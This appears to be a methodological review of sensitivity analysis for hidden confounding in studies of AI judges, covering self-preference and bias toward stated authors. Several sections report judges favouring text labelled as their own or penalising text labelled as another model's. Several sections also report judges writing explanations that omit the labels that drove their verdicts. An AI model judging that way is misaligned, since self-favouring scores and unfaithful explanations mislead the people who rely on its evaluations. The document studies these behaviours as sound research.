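In the four-family panel, same-family judges gave answers average support of 0.551, and the other judges gave 0.483. If we treat support as a rate of winning, the risk ratio is 1.14 and the E-value is 1.54. For example, a trait found in every same-family answer and 65% of the others would be just strong enough to produce the gap if it raised support from 0.357 to 0.551. A trait twice as common in same-family answers would need to multiply support by 1.33, and one 1.3 times as common would need to multiply it by 2.15. If the trait were less than 1.14 times as common, no effect on support could produce the gap.

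Reaching the E-value is necessary but usually not sufficient for a confounder to explain an observed association. For example, a trait found in 31% of same-family answers and 20% of the others is about 1.54 times as common in same-family answers. If it also multiplied support by 1.54, it would create a support ratio of only about 1.05.

The figure of 1.54 also does not account for the panel's design. All four judges saw every answer, so no trait of the answers could be more common in the same-family comparisons, and A is 1 for every such trait. The E-value would be informative if the same averages came from a study in which each judge scored different answers. It does not address the panel's other problems, such as judges that respond unequally to quality.

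The E-value also depends on which outcome the analyst counts. Suppose same-family answers win 95% of comparisons and other answers win 90%. The ratio of wins is 1.06, with an E-value of 1.30, but the ratio of losses is 2, with an E-value of 3.41. Both E-values are correct, and a confounder would have to satisfy both conditions to explain the difference.

In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) calculated E-values for the behaviour of language models. They asked ten models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and measured how much accuracy depended on superficial cues. The largest E-value they highlight is 3.28, for the effect of name order in the prompt on the small model Qwen3-1.7B. But they presented every pair in both orders, so the order had no hidden causes and its high E-value shows only that its effect was large.

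Hidden confounding is a more realistic concern for the other two cues, popularity and word associations, because the researchers could not assign them. For example, pairs in which the more famous river is also the longer one may differ more in length, which would make them easier. The E-values for these cues were only about 1.1 to 1.6.

No fixed threshold separates a reassuring E-value from a worrying one. When Xiang and colleagues asked four chatbots to assess published medical studies, three reproduced all 11 E-values exactly. But for one association with an E-value of 1.32, Claude answered that unmeasured confounding was "highly likely" to be the explanation, while ChatGPT answered "possibly".

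### The robustness value

For linear regressions, Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, measure a confounder's strength by the share of variance it explains. Their robustness value (RV) is a share of the variance that the regression leaves unexplained. A confounder that explains this share of both group membership and the verdict is just strong enough to reduce the group coefficient to zero. Readers can calculate it from the coefficient's t-value and the degrees of freedom (df), which is roughly the number of observations minus the number of coefficients:

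f = |t| / √df

RV = ½ × [√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²]

With t = 4 and 1,000 degrees of freedom, partial Cohen's f is 0.126 and the robustness value is about 12%. A confounder that explains 6% of the residual variance in both the treatment and the outcome would be enough to make the coefficient lose significance at the 5% level.

A confounder that explains less than 12% of the variance in group membership can overturn the result if it explains enough of the variance in the verdict. It needs to explain only 3.1% of the variance in group membership if it explains half of the remaining variance in the verdict, and 1.6% if it explains all of the remaining variance.

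Noisy human scores can create a confounder of this kind, which is the part of quality they miss. In an earlier example, an unbiased judge's scores rose by 0.8 points for each point of quality. Its own answers were half a point better and the human scores had a reliability of 0.5, so it seemed to favour itself by 0.2 points (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5). Suppose also that half the answers are the judge's own, that quality has a standard deviation of one point within each group, and that half of the remaining variance in the judge's scores is random noise. With 1,000 degrees of freedom, the false self-preference would have a t-value of 3.9 and an RV of nearly 12%. The confounder would explain 50% of the remaining variance in the judge's scores but only 2.9% of the remaining variance in authorship.

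The RV also shows why a large sample does not protect against confounding. A study can easily collect 100,000 verdicts from AI judges, and with that many, a t-value of 4 corresponds to an RV of only 1.3%.

A low RV can be a useful warning, as in the peer-review study by Sharma and colleagues. Their first estimate of favouritism was 0.376 points, with a confidence interval that implies a t-value of about 4.7. With 20,000 or more reviews, the RV is at most about 3%. The estimate fell to 0.096 points when they compared reviews of the same paper.

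The same omitted-variable reasoning applies to experiments that edit a text, because an edit may change more than its author intended.

### Benchmarks from measured variables

Researchers often judge whether a confounder of a given strength is plausible by comparing it with a variable they have measured, which is called benchmarking. Cinelli and Hazlett use a survey from Darfur, which found that people injured in attacks on their villages held more favourable attitudes to peace. The robustness value (RV) for this result was 13.9%.

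Within a village, attackers knew little about the individuals they harmed, but the Janjaweed militia did target women for sexual violence. A person's sex was therefore probably the strongest influence on whether they suffered harm. A hidden confounder as strong as sex would explain 12% of the remaining variance in attitudes and 1% of the remaining variance in harm, which would leave 77% of the estimated effect. A confounder three times as strong would leave 32%, and the result might no longer be statistically significant.

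Cinelli and Hazlett show that omitting a confounder distorts the estimated strength of a measured variable. The common practice of reading that strength directly off the regression and assuming that the hidden confounder is equally strong can therefore mislead. Cinelli and Hazlett's procedure corrects for this distortion by considering only the part of the confounder that is unrelated to the measured variables.

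*Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) reports that many older methods can lead to wrong conclusions about robustness when measured and hidden variables are correlated. Studies of text will usually have this problem, since clarity, for example, is likely to be related to both length and human scores.

The more basic objection is that the measured variables may be a poor guide to the hidden ones. In *Play Favorites*, for example, the association between length and judges' scores nearly disappeared once the regression included human scores. Showing that a result could survive a confounder "as strong as length" would therefore rule out only very weak confounders.

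Human scores would be a better benchmark in that study. When their reliability is 0.5, the part of quality they miss is about as strong as the part they capture. In the example of the unbiased judge, a hidden confounder as strong as the human scores would remove nearly all of the false self-preference, so using this benchmark would correctly show that confounding could explain the result.

### Rosenbaum's gamma

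The statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed a measure for matched pairs, called gamma (Γ). The proxy test of self-preference has such pairs, each consisting of a judge's own wrong answer and another model's wrong answer to the same question. Suppose there are 100 questions on which the judge backs exactly one of the two, and it backs its own answer on 70 of them. The analysis works as follows:

1. With no bias and no confounding, the judge is equally likely to back either answer, so its chance of backing its own is 50%.
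2. A hidden trait, such as plausibility, may be more common in the judge's own answers. Γ is the most by which the trait can multiply the odds that an answer is the judge's own rather than the proxy's.
3. The chance that an unbiased judge backs its own answer can then be as high as Γ / (1 + Γ).
4. The analyst raises Γ until a result of 70 out of 100 is no longer significant at the 5% level.

Here this happens at a Γ of about 1.6, which corresponds to a chance of about 62%. An earlier example assumed that 80% of a judge's own errors were subtle, compared with 40% of the proxies' errors. That corresponds to a Γ of 6, so a difference in subtlety could in principle explain this result.

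Gamma is a pessimistic measure because it lets the hidden trait determine the outcome completely. In the earlier example, a subtle error raised the vote only from 0.3 to 0.5, an effect much too weak to produce 70 out of 100. The Gamma threshold also depends on sample size. If the judge had backed its own answer on 700 of 1,000 questions, the threshold would be 2.1, even though the proportion is the same.

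Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, applied gamma to conversations with deployed language models. Kireyev studied whether users are less likely to continue a conversation after a model refuses a request. Because models generate answers with some randomness, the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a near-identical one, and Kireyev treats this variation as a natural experiment. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and data source in the main analysis, a refusal significantly reduced the share of users who sent another message, by 3 to 17 percentage points.

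Six of the 13 had a gamma above 3, which Kireyev treats as strong. Three of these six came from a simple comparison that matched prompts only on their risk score. The main analysis also adjusted for the prompts' content, and its estimates were much smaller.

| Model | Gamma | Effect when matched on risk score | Effect after adjusting for content (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general traffic | 4.94 | −13.1 | −1.0 (−2.4 to 0.4) |
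| Vicuna-33b | 4.22 | −32.8 | −11.9 (−16.0 to −7.7) |
| Koala-13b | 3.13 | −16.0 | −3.1 (−6.4 to 0.2) |

*Effects in percentage points.*

For two of the three models, an effect that seemed robust was no longer distinguishable from zero after adjusting for a variable the simple comparison left out. So a gamma of 3 or even 5 provides little reassurance when the matching ignores something as important as what the user asked. The highest gamma in the main panel, 6.34 for the original GPT-4, is more convincing because it comes from pairs matched on content as well as risk.

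Kireyev also examined errors in the labels, since an AI judge had decided which responses were refusals. Suppose some of the labelled refusals were really answers. In the worst case for the finding, none of the users who received them continued, so the mislabelled cases drag down the apparent rate after refusals. The effect would vanish if the mislabelled share reached:

1 − (share who continued after a labelled refusal) / (share who would have continued without it)

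If these shares are 30% and 40%, the threshold is 25%. In the seven significant cases, it was between 24% and 51%, at least twice the rate at which a second classifier disagreed with the refusal labels. However, the formula somewhat overestimated the threshold. When Kireyev changed the labels and reran the whole analysis for two models, the effect vanished at 24.5% for one, where the formula gave 28.9%, and at 17.6% for the other, where it gave 31.5%.

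Studies that use software to guess who wrote a text, as Sharma and colleagues did, could run the same check.

### A robust total effect with a fragile split

Mediation analysis has an additional weakness, which is that the mediator and the verdict may share a hidden cause. Imai and colleagues measure this with an error correlation, ρ. It is the correlation between the unexplained part of the mediator and the unexplained part of the outcome, in a linear model where group affects the mediator and both affect the outcome. Standard mediation analysis assumes that ρ is zero. For any other value, the indirect effect is:

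Indirect effect = β × (σ_Y / σ_M) × [r − ρ × √((1 − r²) / (1 − ρ²))]

β is the effect of group on the mediator. The σ terms are the standard deviations of the outcome and the mediator within groups, and r is the correlation between the two within groups. The analyst can estimate all of these from the data, but not ρ. The indirect effect is zero when ρ equals r, because hidden causes then account for the whole correlation between mediator and outcome.

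In the earlier linear example, same-family answers receive 0.30 more support, and adjusting for familiarity removes 61% of that difference. The results below assume that familiarity and support have a correlation of 0.2 within groups.

| Error correlation ρ | Effect through familiarity | Direct effect | Share through familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.273 | 0.027 | 91% |
| 0 | 0.183 | 0.117 | 61% |
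| 0.1 | 0.093 | 0.207 | 31% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.300 | 0% |

The total effect is 0.30 in every row, so even an experiment that established it conclusively would not show how much of it is direct and how much is mediated. To produce a ρ of 0.2, a hidden trait such as clarity would need to explain only 20% of the within-group variance in familiarity and 20% of the unexplained variance in support.

Some indirect effects hold up better under this test. In the newscast experiment about the Ku Klux Klan rally, the estimated indirect effect through concern for public order was −0.51 points on a seven-point scale of tolerance. Its sign would change only if ρ were below −0.68. Confounding by political ideology would probably not reverse the sign, because Imai and colleagues expected conservatives to be both more concerned about order and more tolerant of the Klan, which would make ρ positive and the true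 indirect effect more negative.

However, that result assumed a linear model. Imai and colleagues repeated the analysis without this assumption, with the mediator and outcome reduced to high or low. Hidden confounding of about 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, was then enough to make the sign uncertain. This scale is not directly comparable with the first, but the contrast suggests that much of the earlier robustness came from assuming linearity.

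*Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2016) avoids the linear model by extending the authors' earlier formula. A is now the ratio of the hidden trait's prevalence in one group to its prevalence in the other, among items with the same mediator value. B is the factor by which the trait multiplies the outcome among same-family items with the same mediator value. The true direct effect, as a ratio, is at least the estimated one divided by A × B / (A + B − 1). The indirect effect rises by whatever factor the direct effect falls, so their product, the total effect, stays the same.

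In the paper's example, certain gene variants multiply the risk of lung cancer by 1.72 through routes other than smoking. To explain this away, A and B must both exceed 1.72, and the larger must be at least 2.83. If A is at most 1.40, which is plausible because the variants have only a weak link with smoking, no value of B is large enough. (The paper gives a threshold of 11.47 for B in this case, which contradicts its own rule that the bounding factor is always smaller than A.)

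The method also applies to the worked example in which uncertainty was the mediator. The direct effect there raised average support from 0.45 to 0.50, a ratio of 1.11. The illustration of collider bias in the same section assumed that, among items the judge was certain about, hard questions made up 44% of same-family answers and 30% of other-family answers. That makes A about 1.46, so B would have to be about 1.47 to explain the whole direct effect. If a question being hard raised support from 0.40 to 0.60, a ratio of 1.5, the direct effect could be zero. Question difficulty would not confound the total effect, because both families answered the same questions.

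Neither method covers a confounder that group membership itself causes, such as familiarity.

### Bounds that assume nothing about the confounder

Analysts can also calculate the full range of effects compatible with the data, without specifying how strong the confounding is. This range is usually too wide to be useful. Suppose a study reports win rates of 0.551 for same-family answers and 0.483 for other answers, a quarter of the answers are same-family, and the two groups may differ in any unmeasured way. The study can't observe how the same-family answers would have done if a model from another family had written them, or how the other answers would have done if a same-family model had. Setting these unknown win rates to 0 or 1 puts the effect of family anywhere from −0.47 to 0.53.

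Mediation has the same problem even if researchers assign group membership at random. Imai and colleagues show that when the mediator and outcome each have two values, the range for the indirect effect always includes zero. In the worked example, the estimate is 0.03, and their formula gives a range from −0.40 to 0.50.

Some methods need fewer assumptions than the E-value and give narrower ranges. *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) presents bounds for yes-or-no outcomes that require one fewer parameter than Ding and VanderWeele's and can be tighter. The method also covers natural direct and indirect effects when group and outcome share a hidden cause.

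### How often researchers use these tools

Sensitivity analysis is uncommon even in fields that depend on observational data. Cinelli and Hazlett examined papers that three leading political science journals published in 2017. Of the 64 that clearly described a strategy for identifying causal effects without a randomized experiment, only four included a formal sensitivity analysis.

Sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding seems to be even rarer in research on AI judges. One search of studies of judge bias found no examples, though it could easily have missed some. The closest result was *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026), which uses "sensitivity" differently, to mean how much a judge's scores change across altered versions of its input. Its guarantee covers only biases that have been measured, and the paper warns that the guarantee can be misleading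 if a larger source of bias has been missed.

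## Experiments that change the stated author

In experiments that change only the stated author, researchers show a judge the same text twice, once described as the judge's own work and once as another model's, and compare the scores. Hidden traits of the text cannot confound the comparison because the text does not change.

### Label effects and authorship effects

Let S(t, ℓ) be a judge's score for text t when the prompt contains label ℓ. The label effect is the average over a set of texts of:

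S(t, own) − S(t, other)

This is a total effect, including any part that runs through the judge's certainty.

The authorship effect concerns ordinary judging, where there is usually no label. If t₁ is the judge's own answer to a prompt and t₀ is another model's, it is the average of:

S(t₁, none) − S(t₀, none)

The authorship effect is measured between two texts that differ in wording, length, quality and familiarity, so it combines all the causes that regressions and matched comparisons are meant to separate. It can occur without a label effect, as in a judge that rewards predictable prose and ignores labels. A label effect can also occur alone, as in a judge that favours any text it is told is its own but cannot recognize its own writing.

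Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, measured two similar effects separately: how other people's views affect a model's answer, and how they affect a judge's rating of that answer. A model answered a question, then answered it again after reading the views of six named people. When all six gave the same wrong answer to a question from the TruthfulQA benchmark, the average estimated probability that the model's new answer endorsed it was 32.6%, compared with 14.2% when the model answered again without the views. Judges then rated the same final answer with and without the six views in the prompt. With the views, Mistral-7B tended to give higher ratings when the people were right and lower ratings when they were wrong, while GPT-4o and three other judges did the reverse. Comparing only the final ratings would have combined the two effects.

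### Ten judges and two labels

Chae and colleagues tested judges with and without labels on the same material. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 items from a pool of 200 one-sentence story constraints. The selections contain no prose by the models, but a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, "dimensionality" (how much the constraints depend on one another) and "tellability" (whether the story is worth telling).

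In the first experiment, the judges saw no labels. A judge's average score for its own selections minus its average for other models' selections ranged from +1.09 for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for Qwen3.6-35B. Differences in quality explain much of this range, since nearly every judge gave Kimi's selections high scores. Chae and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that adjusts for each judge's severity and the quality of each model's selections.

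| Analysis | Average self-preference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All ten judges | 0.181 | 0.13 to 0.23 |
| Without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 | 0.003 | −0.05 to 0.06 |
| All ten, with self-preference free to vary by judge | 0.181 | −0.08 to 0.44 |

Adjusting for quality and severity alone did not remove the gap. It disappeared only when the researchers also dropped two judges that gave nearly every selection one of two adjacent scores. These two hardly favoured their own selections in the raw data, with gaps of +0.04 and −0.08. They probably raised the estimate by failing to mark down their own weak work, as the Yi judge may have done in the four-family panel.

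The third analysis keeps all ten judges and finds no significant self-preference on average. It estimates that self-preference varies between judges with a standard deviation of 0.41 points, so individual judges may still be noticeably biased for or against themselves.

For the second experiment, Chae and colleagues paired each judge's own selections with selections by other models that the judge had scored almost equally without labels. This gave 40 pairs per judge. Each judge scored every selection in its pairs under two labels, "your own selection" and "another language model". Judges' own selections averaged 4.92 when labeled as their own and 4.50 when labeled as another model's, and other models' selections averaged 4.91 and 4.48.

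| Effect on the average score | All ten judges | Without the two weak judges |
|---|---|---|
| Label (own rather than other) | +0.43 (p < 0.001) | +0.47 (p < 0.001) |
| Actual source (own rather than other) | +0.02 (p = 0.689) | +0.08 (p = 0.293) |
| Interaction of label and source | −0.01 (p = 0.823) | −0.02 (p = 0.638) |

The label changed the scores by about the same amount regardless of who had made the selection. The effect of source was near zero, but this does not show that real authorship has no influence on judges' scores. Suppose a judge adds half a point to its own selections. It gives 4.5 to one that deserves 4.0, and the matching procedure pairs this with another model's selection that deserves 4.5. The estimated effect of source is then zero despite the bias. Chae and colleagues therefore treat this estimate as a check that the matching worked.

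Compared with no label, the "own" label raised scores by an average of 0.15 points across the ten judges and the "other" label lowered them by 0.28, so about two thirds of the label effect was a penalty for work attributed to other models. Six judges showed both effects. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for texts labelled "own", GPT-5.5 only lowered them for texts labelled "other", and Llama 4 Maverick lowered them under both labels. Telling a judge which texts come from other models could therefore bias it even if it isn't told which texts are its own.

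The researchers repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals that the same models had written and another model had rewritten in a uniform style. On a scale from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.196 and novelty by 0.244 but lowered feasibility by 0.116, so it does not simply make judges more generous.

The self-preference that the label effect implies in ordinary judging depends on how well judges recognize their own work. If a judge classifies 60% of its own texts and 40% of other models' texts as its own, and this affects its scores as much as a label would (0.43 points), its self-preference would be (0.6 − 0.4) × 0.43, or about 0.09 points.

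### Author identities in peer review

The audit *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, August 2026) found no effect of author identity. Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed 165 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Each paper appeared without authors, with authors from highly ranked universities, and with authors from invented institutions that sounded small.

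| Reviewer | No authors shown | High prestige | Low prestige |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 7.43 | 7.44 | 7.38 |
| Pixtral-Large | 7.11 | 7.13 | 7.08 |

Alharbi also planted errors in some of the papers and found that author identity did not significantly change how often the reviewers caught them. Compared with anonymous papers, the odds ratios were 1.09 for high prestige (p = 0.19) and 1.04 for low prestige (p = 0.49). The paper reports average scores without a test or confidence interval, so its conclusion that affiliation did not affect scores is based only on how small the differences look.

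The gaps between high and low prestige are 0.06 and 0.05 points, or 0.8% and 0.7% of the score. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) found effects of that size in a larger experiment and called them bias. They had GPT-4o-mini assess ten published papers under 40 invented names and four real universities, and collected 402,500 responses. Replacing Harvard or Stanford with a less prestigious public university in the same state lowered quality scores by 1.0% when the model acted as editor and 0.6% when it acted as reviewer, both significant at the 1% level.

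The two studies' results therefore differ mainly in statistical significance, not in the size of the effect. With 165 papers, a gap of 0.06 points is significant at the 5% level only if its standard deviation across papers is below about 0.4 points. Howell and colleagues had far more responses, but these came from only ten papers, so their estimate of the average effect is more reliable for those papers than for papers in general.

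Coarse scores can also hide a small effect. Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, changed the affiliations on 252 ICLR 2025 submissions and compared the ratings from nine models. Ministral 8B gave accepted papers the same whole-number rating in 94.2% of comparisons between a higher-ranked and a lower-ranked university. The researchers then averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. On this finer measure, the model rated papers higher with the higher-ranked university in 68.6% of comparisons and with the lower-ranked one in 26.6%.

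Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that alignment training may mask an underlying preference. Rounding alone could produce the same pattern, because an average that rises from 6.10 to 6.14 still rounds to 6. The 68.6% figure also includes wins by as little as 0.01, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its size. For GPT-4o-mini, the higher-ranked university won 15.3% of whole-number comparisons on accepted papers and lost 6.2%. If every win and loss was by one point, the average gap was about 0.09 points, close to the gaps in Alharbi's audit.

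Alharbi's reviewers also hardly distinguished good papers from bad ones. Without figures or author names, their average scores for different groups of papers ranged only from 7.0 to 7.2, while human averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8. A prestige gap of 0.06 points is small, but it is almost a third of the reviewers' 0.2-point range.

Low statistical power and coarse scores do not explain why Chae and colleagues found a much larger effect. Their label effect was about 7% of the scale's range, compared with 0.7% for the larger gap in Alharbi's audit. Several differences between the studies could account for this:

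- *The label.* "Your own selection" says something about the judge, while an affiliation says something about a stranger. Even among facts about strangers, the effects vary. In the study by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini preferred an author with 100 top publications to one with none in over 40% of comparisons on accepted papers, far more often than it preferred the higher-ranked university. Alharbi's invented institutions may also have seemed unfamiliar rather than unprestigious.
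- *The task.* A list of story constraints has no verifiable quality, and the label opens the prompt. In a full research paper, the affiliation is a tiny part of the text. The label effect on research proposals, about 2% of the scale, fell between the two.
- *The judge.* Chae and colleagues used mostly newer and larger models, and even these reacted differently to the same two labels.

Labeling Alharbi's papers "own" or "other", and keeping the same two reviewers, would separate the effect of the label from the effects of the task and the judge. Naming the model that wrote a text may affect a judge less than calling the text "your own", since revealing the authors' names barely changed self-preference in the medical panel.

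### Labels that explanations leave out

Judges often give reasons for their verdicts, and an auditor might hope these show whether a label affected the verdict. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested this with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash in *The Silent Judge*. The judges compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. A sentence after each text stated either when it was written or its source, given as a human, an expert, a language model or unknown.

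On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950, and 42% of the time when the dates were swapped. On the stories, Gemini chose the first text 83% of the time when the labels attributed it to a human and the second to a language model, and 61% of the time when the labels were swapped. None of the explanations mentioned a label. With only 100 pairs per condition, the smaller shifts of 3 to 5 points could easily be due to chance, but the largest are hard to attribute to it. A date might be useful information to a judge that cannot check a fact, but relying on a label is harder to justify when judging short stories.

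A follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), used six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Gender labels had little effect, with shifts of at most 6 points, and no explanation mentioned them. Other labels influenced the judges in some cases but not in others, and in both kinds of case the explanations mentioned the label only some of the time.

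| Judge and material | Labels | Shift in choices (points) | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, stories | 2025 or 1950 | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B, stories | Educated or uneducated author | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B, factual answers | 2025 or 1950 | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3 235B, factual answers | Black or white author | −3 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B, factual answers | Black or white author | 0 | 25% |

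*A positive shift favours the first label in each row.*

An auditor who relied on the explanations would miss the strong effect of dates on Claude 3 Haiku and suspect Qwen3 of an ethnic bias that barely shows in its choices. However, the shifts are net figures, so an ethnicity label that changed equally many verdicts in each direction would produce a shift of zero.

Explanations sometimes reveal an influence. One review in the study by Macharla Vasu and colleagues noted that the authors came from Carnegie Mellon, "so that's a good sign".

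In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) examined whether labels change an explanation even when the verdict stays the same. Five small judges compared two paraphrased summaries by the same model. Labels attributed one to a language model and the other to a traditional algorithm. Gemma 2 9B chose the first summary 540 times out of 1,000 without labels and every time with them. After the labels were swapped, it still chose the first summary 800 times, although a preference for one of the stated sources should have reversed the result. The labels clearly changed the verdicts, but it is uncertain whether the judges were responding to the stated sources.

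Tapwal and colleagues report that the explanations also changed greatly where the verdict did not, by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite). These values are implausibly high for two explanations of the same verdict on the same texts, and the measure never exceeded 0.28 in the paper's tests of longer or more confident wording. A second measure shows whether an explanation is closer in meaning to the source the label favours than to the other. Its highest score was about 0.43, below the 0.5 that would indicate no lean. The study is therefore only weak evidence that explanations adapt to labels.

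### Stated reasons and mediation

In both studies by Marioriyad and colleagues, the prompt required the judge to give its choice first and its reason second. A language model writes its output in order, so the written reason could not have influenced the choice and cannot be a mediator.

An explanation that omits the label does not show that the label acted directly. In the experiment by Chae and colleagues, the "own" label raised scores for identical selections by 0.53 for originality and 0.29 for coherence. A judge that explains its verdict by calling a selection original may be correctly reporting its assessment but leaving out that the label raised it, in which case the label affected the verdict through perceived originality. Alternatively, the judge may have responded to the label directly and then given the same explanation because it sounded respectable.

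A model's associations with a group also don't reliably predict its verdicts. Howell and colleagues audited GPT-4o-mini's assessments of papers and had a different OpenAI model generate fictional CVs for the stated authors. In those CVs, 54.6% of the men and 31.1% of the women had tenure, but the average effect of gender on GPT-4o-mini's assessments was 0.3% or less.

Reasoning written before the verdict can influence it. Tapwal and colleagues tested a procedure in which the judge first writes notes with supporting quotations, then scores the summaries using only those notes. Labels then hardly changed the verdicts. Gemma 2 9B declared 937 ties out of 1,000 without labels and 925 with them. Some of this stability may come from the judge declaring ties more readily, since it never declared one when it gave its verdict directly. The ties were probably right, as two human annotators called 94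 and 92 of 100 sampled pairs ties. But even notes written first may reflect the label without mentioning it, so we cannot tell from reading them how much of the label's effect passes through them.

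## Experiments that edit the answer or the suspected mediator

Experiments that change only the author label cannot show whether a judge responds to wording, length or familiarity. To test those, researchers have to edit the text, which usually changes more than one thing. Changing "he" to "she" throughout a medical case changes the patient's gender, but it also changes how predictable the sentences are and may make other details read oddly. Statisticians call this a compound treatment. Researchers could also change the gender through a name or an explicit statement, and each version might affect the output differently, so there is no single "effect of gender".

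### Paraphrases as a baseline

One remedy is to compare the edit's effect with that of another edit that should not matter. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) did this with 919 medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed the model's answer 14.9% of the time, but paraphrasing a single sentence changed it 14.1% of the time, so the first figure alone is not evidence of a strong response to gender.

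The result shows that the 14.9% figure is a poor measure of sensitivity to gender, but the difference of 0.8 points is not evidence that gender has no effect. If the two kinds of flip were independent, a 95% interval for the difference would run from about −2.4 to 4.0 points.

The size of the paraphrase also affects how many answers change. Llama 3.1 8B changed 6% of its answers about whether a patient could manage at home when paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens in the patient's description, and 14% when they changed 60% of the tokens. Yang and colleagues therefore measure the share of tokens that the edit of interest changes, and instruct a language model to paraphrase the original while changing about the same share.

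They used this baseline to revisit an earlier study, *MedPerturb*, which had concluded that gender and writing style influence language models' medical decisions. Two Llama models answered three triage questions about each of 100 patients. The edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added hedges such as "maybe", or added exclamations and words such as "really". Five measures of change gave 120 tests in total, and only five were significant after correction for multiple testing. All five were for the exclamatory style with the smaller model, on two of the triage questions.

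The count of five significant results in 120 tests somewhat overstates the case against the earlier study. Three of the five measures use only the final yes-or-no answers, and these measures rarely detected moderate effects in Yang and colleagues' simulations. The other two measures account for 48 tests with reasonable power, of which four were significant. Still, none of the gender tests was significant on any measure. Repeating the original prompt to measure random variation would not have adequately replaced paraphrasing. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 exceeded random variation, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the paraphrase baseline.

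Comparing how often edits and paraphrases flip decisions can also hide a bias in one direction. Suppose paraphrases flip 14% of decisions, half towards "yes" and half towards "no", while changing a patient from male to female flips 15%, with 3% towards "yes" and 12% towards "no". The flip rates are almost equal, but the gender edit lowers the share of "yes" decisions by 9 points, while the paraphrases leave it unchanged.

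Yang and colleagues found a directional effect when they tested for one. Two Qwen3 models read biographies of professors and nurses and chose each person's occupation. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 compared with the paraphrase baseline. For an evenly split model, this would reduce the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. The models were far from evenly split on most biographies, so gender swaps flipped the larger model's answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did.

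These models diagnosed patients, made triage decisions and classified biographies rather than grading answers, so the percentages do not carry over to judges. Experiments on judges still need a baseline, because judges also react to rewording. Mahbub and Feng, for example, reduced self-preference by replacing two words in a judge's own answer. To attribute this to hidden authorship, one would want to test the same procedure on answers the judge did not write, since an awkward synonym might lower any answer's score.

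Paraphrases are a less suitable baseline for judging than for medicine, because rewording a patient description should not change the treatment, but rewording an answer may change its quality. If it does, the baseline is too high and the test will miss real effects. A study of judges should therefore check that people rate the paraphrases and the originals equally.

A similar baseline changed the conclusion of a study that did use judges. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) investigated why a new version of a judge scores research proposals differently from the old one. If the gap arose because the newer version had more background knowledge, giving both versions the same facts should narrow it. Across 128 paired comparisons, the facts narrowed the gap by an estimated 0.06 standard deviations (interval −0.04 to 0.16). The baseline, irrelevant facts in the same format,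 narrowed it by 0.11 to 0.17, so any small effect of the relevant facts apparently came from their format.

### Rewriting a text twice

Editing by hand is slow, so researchers often ask a language model to change one attribute of a text and leave the rest alone. The model usually tidies up other things as well. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, correct for this by rewriting the text a second time. Their method measures how a reward model responds to an attribute such as length or sentiment:

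1. A language model rewrites a text to remove the attribute.
2. The same language model rewrites the result to put the attribute back.
3. The researchers subtract the score of the first rewrite from the score of the second.

If the original lacks the attribute, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it. In both cases, the comparison uses the two rewritten texts and leaves out the original.

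One of the paper's examples is a film review that begins with a vowel and is full of typos. A reward model scored it −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points. GPT-4o then rewrote the review to begin with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, which is almost certainly right.

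Reber and colleagues tested this at scale by adding typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. As the number of typos rose, both the raw comparison and the single rewrite showed a growing penalty for starting with a vowel, while the double rewrite stayed near zero. In a second test, they used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and made long reviews more likely to be positive. The raw comparison then showed a large effect of length. The single rewrite was much better, but its estimate shifted as the correlation grew, while the double rewrite stayed stable.

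The method's guarantee assumes that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and that they add to the score separately from the attribute. Typo corrections meet the first assumption and cancel out, because the rewriter makes them in both directions. But the assumption is doubtful for length. Suppose a reward model ignores length, but the rewriter adds useful details worth 0.3 points when it lengthens an answer and loses details worth 0.1 when it shortens one. The double rewrite will then show a length effect of 0.3 for originally long answers and 0.1 for originally short ones, although the true effect is zero.

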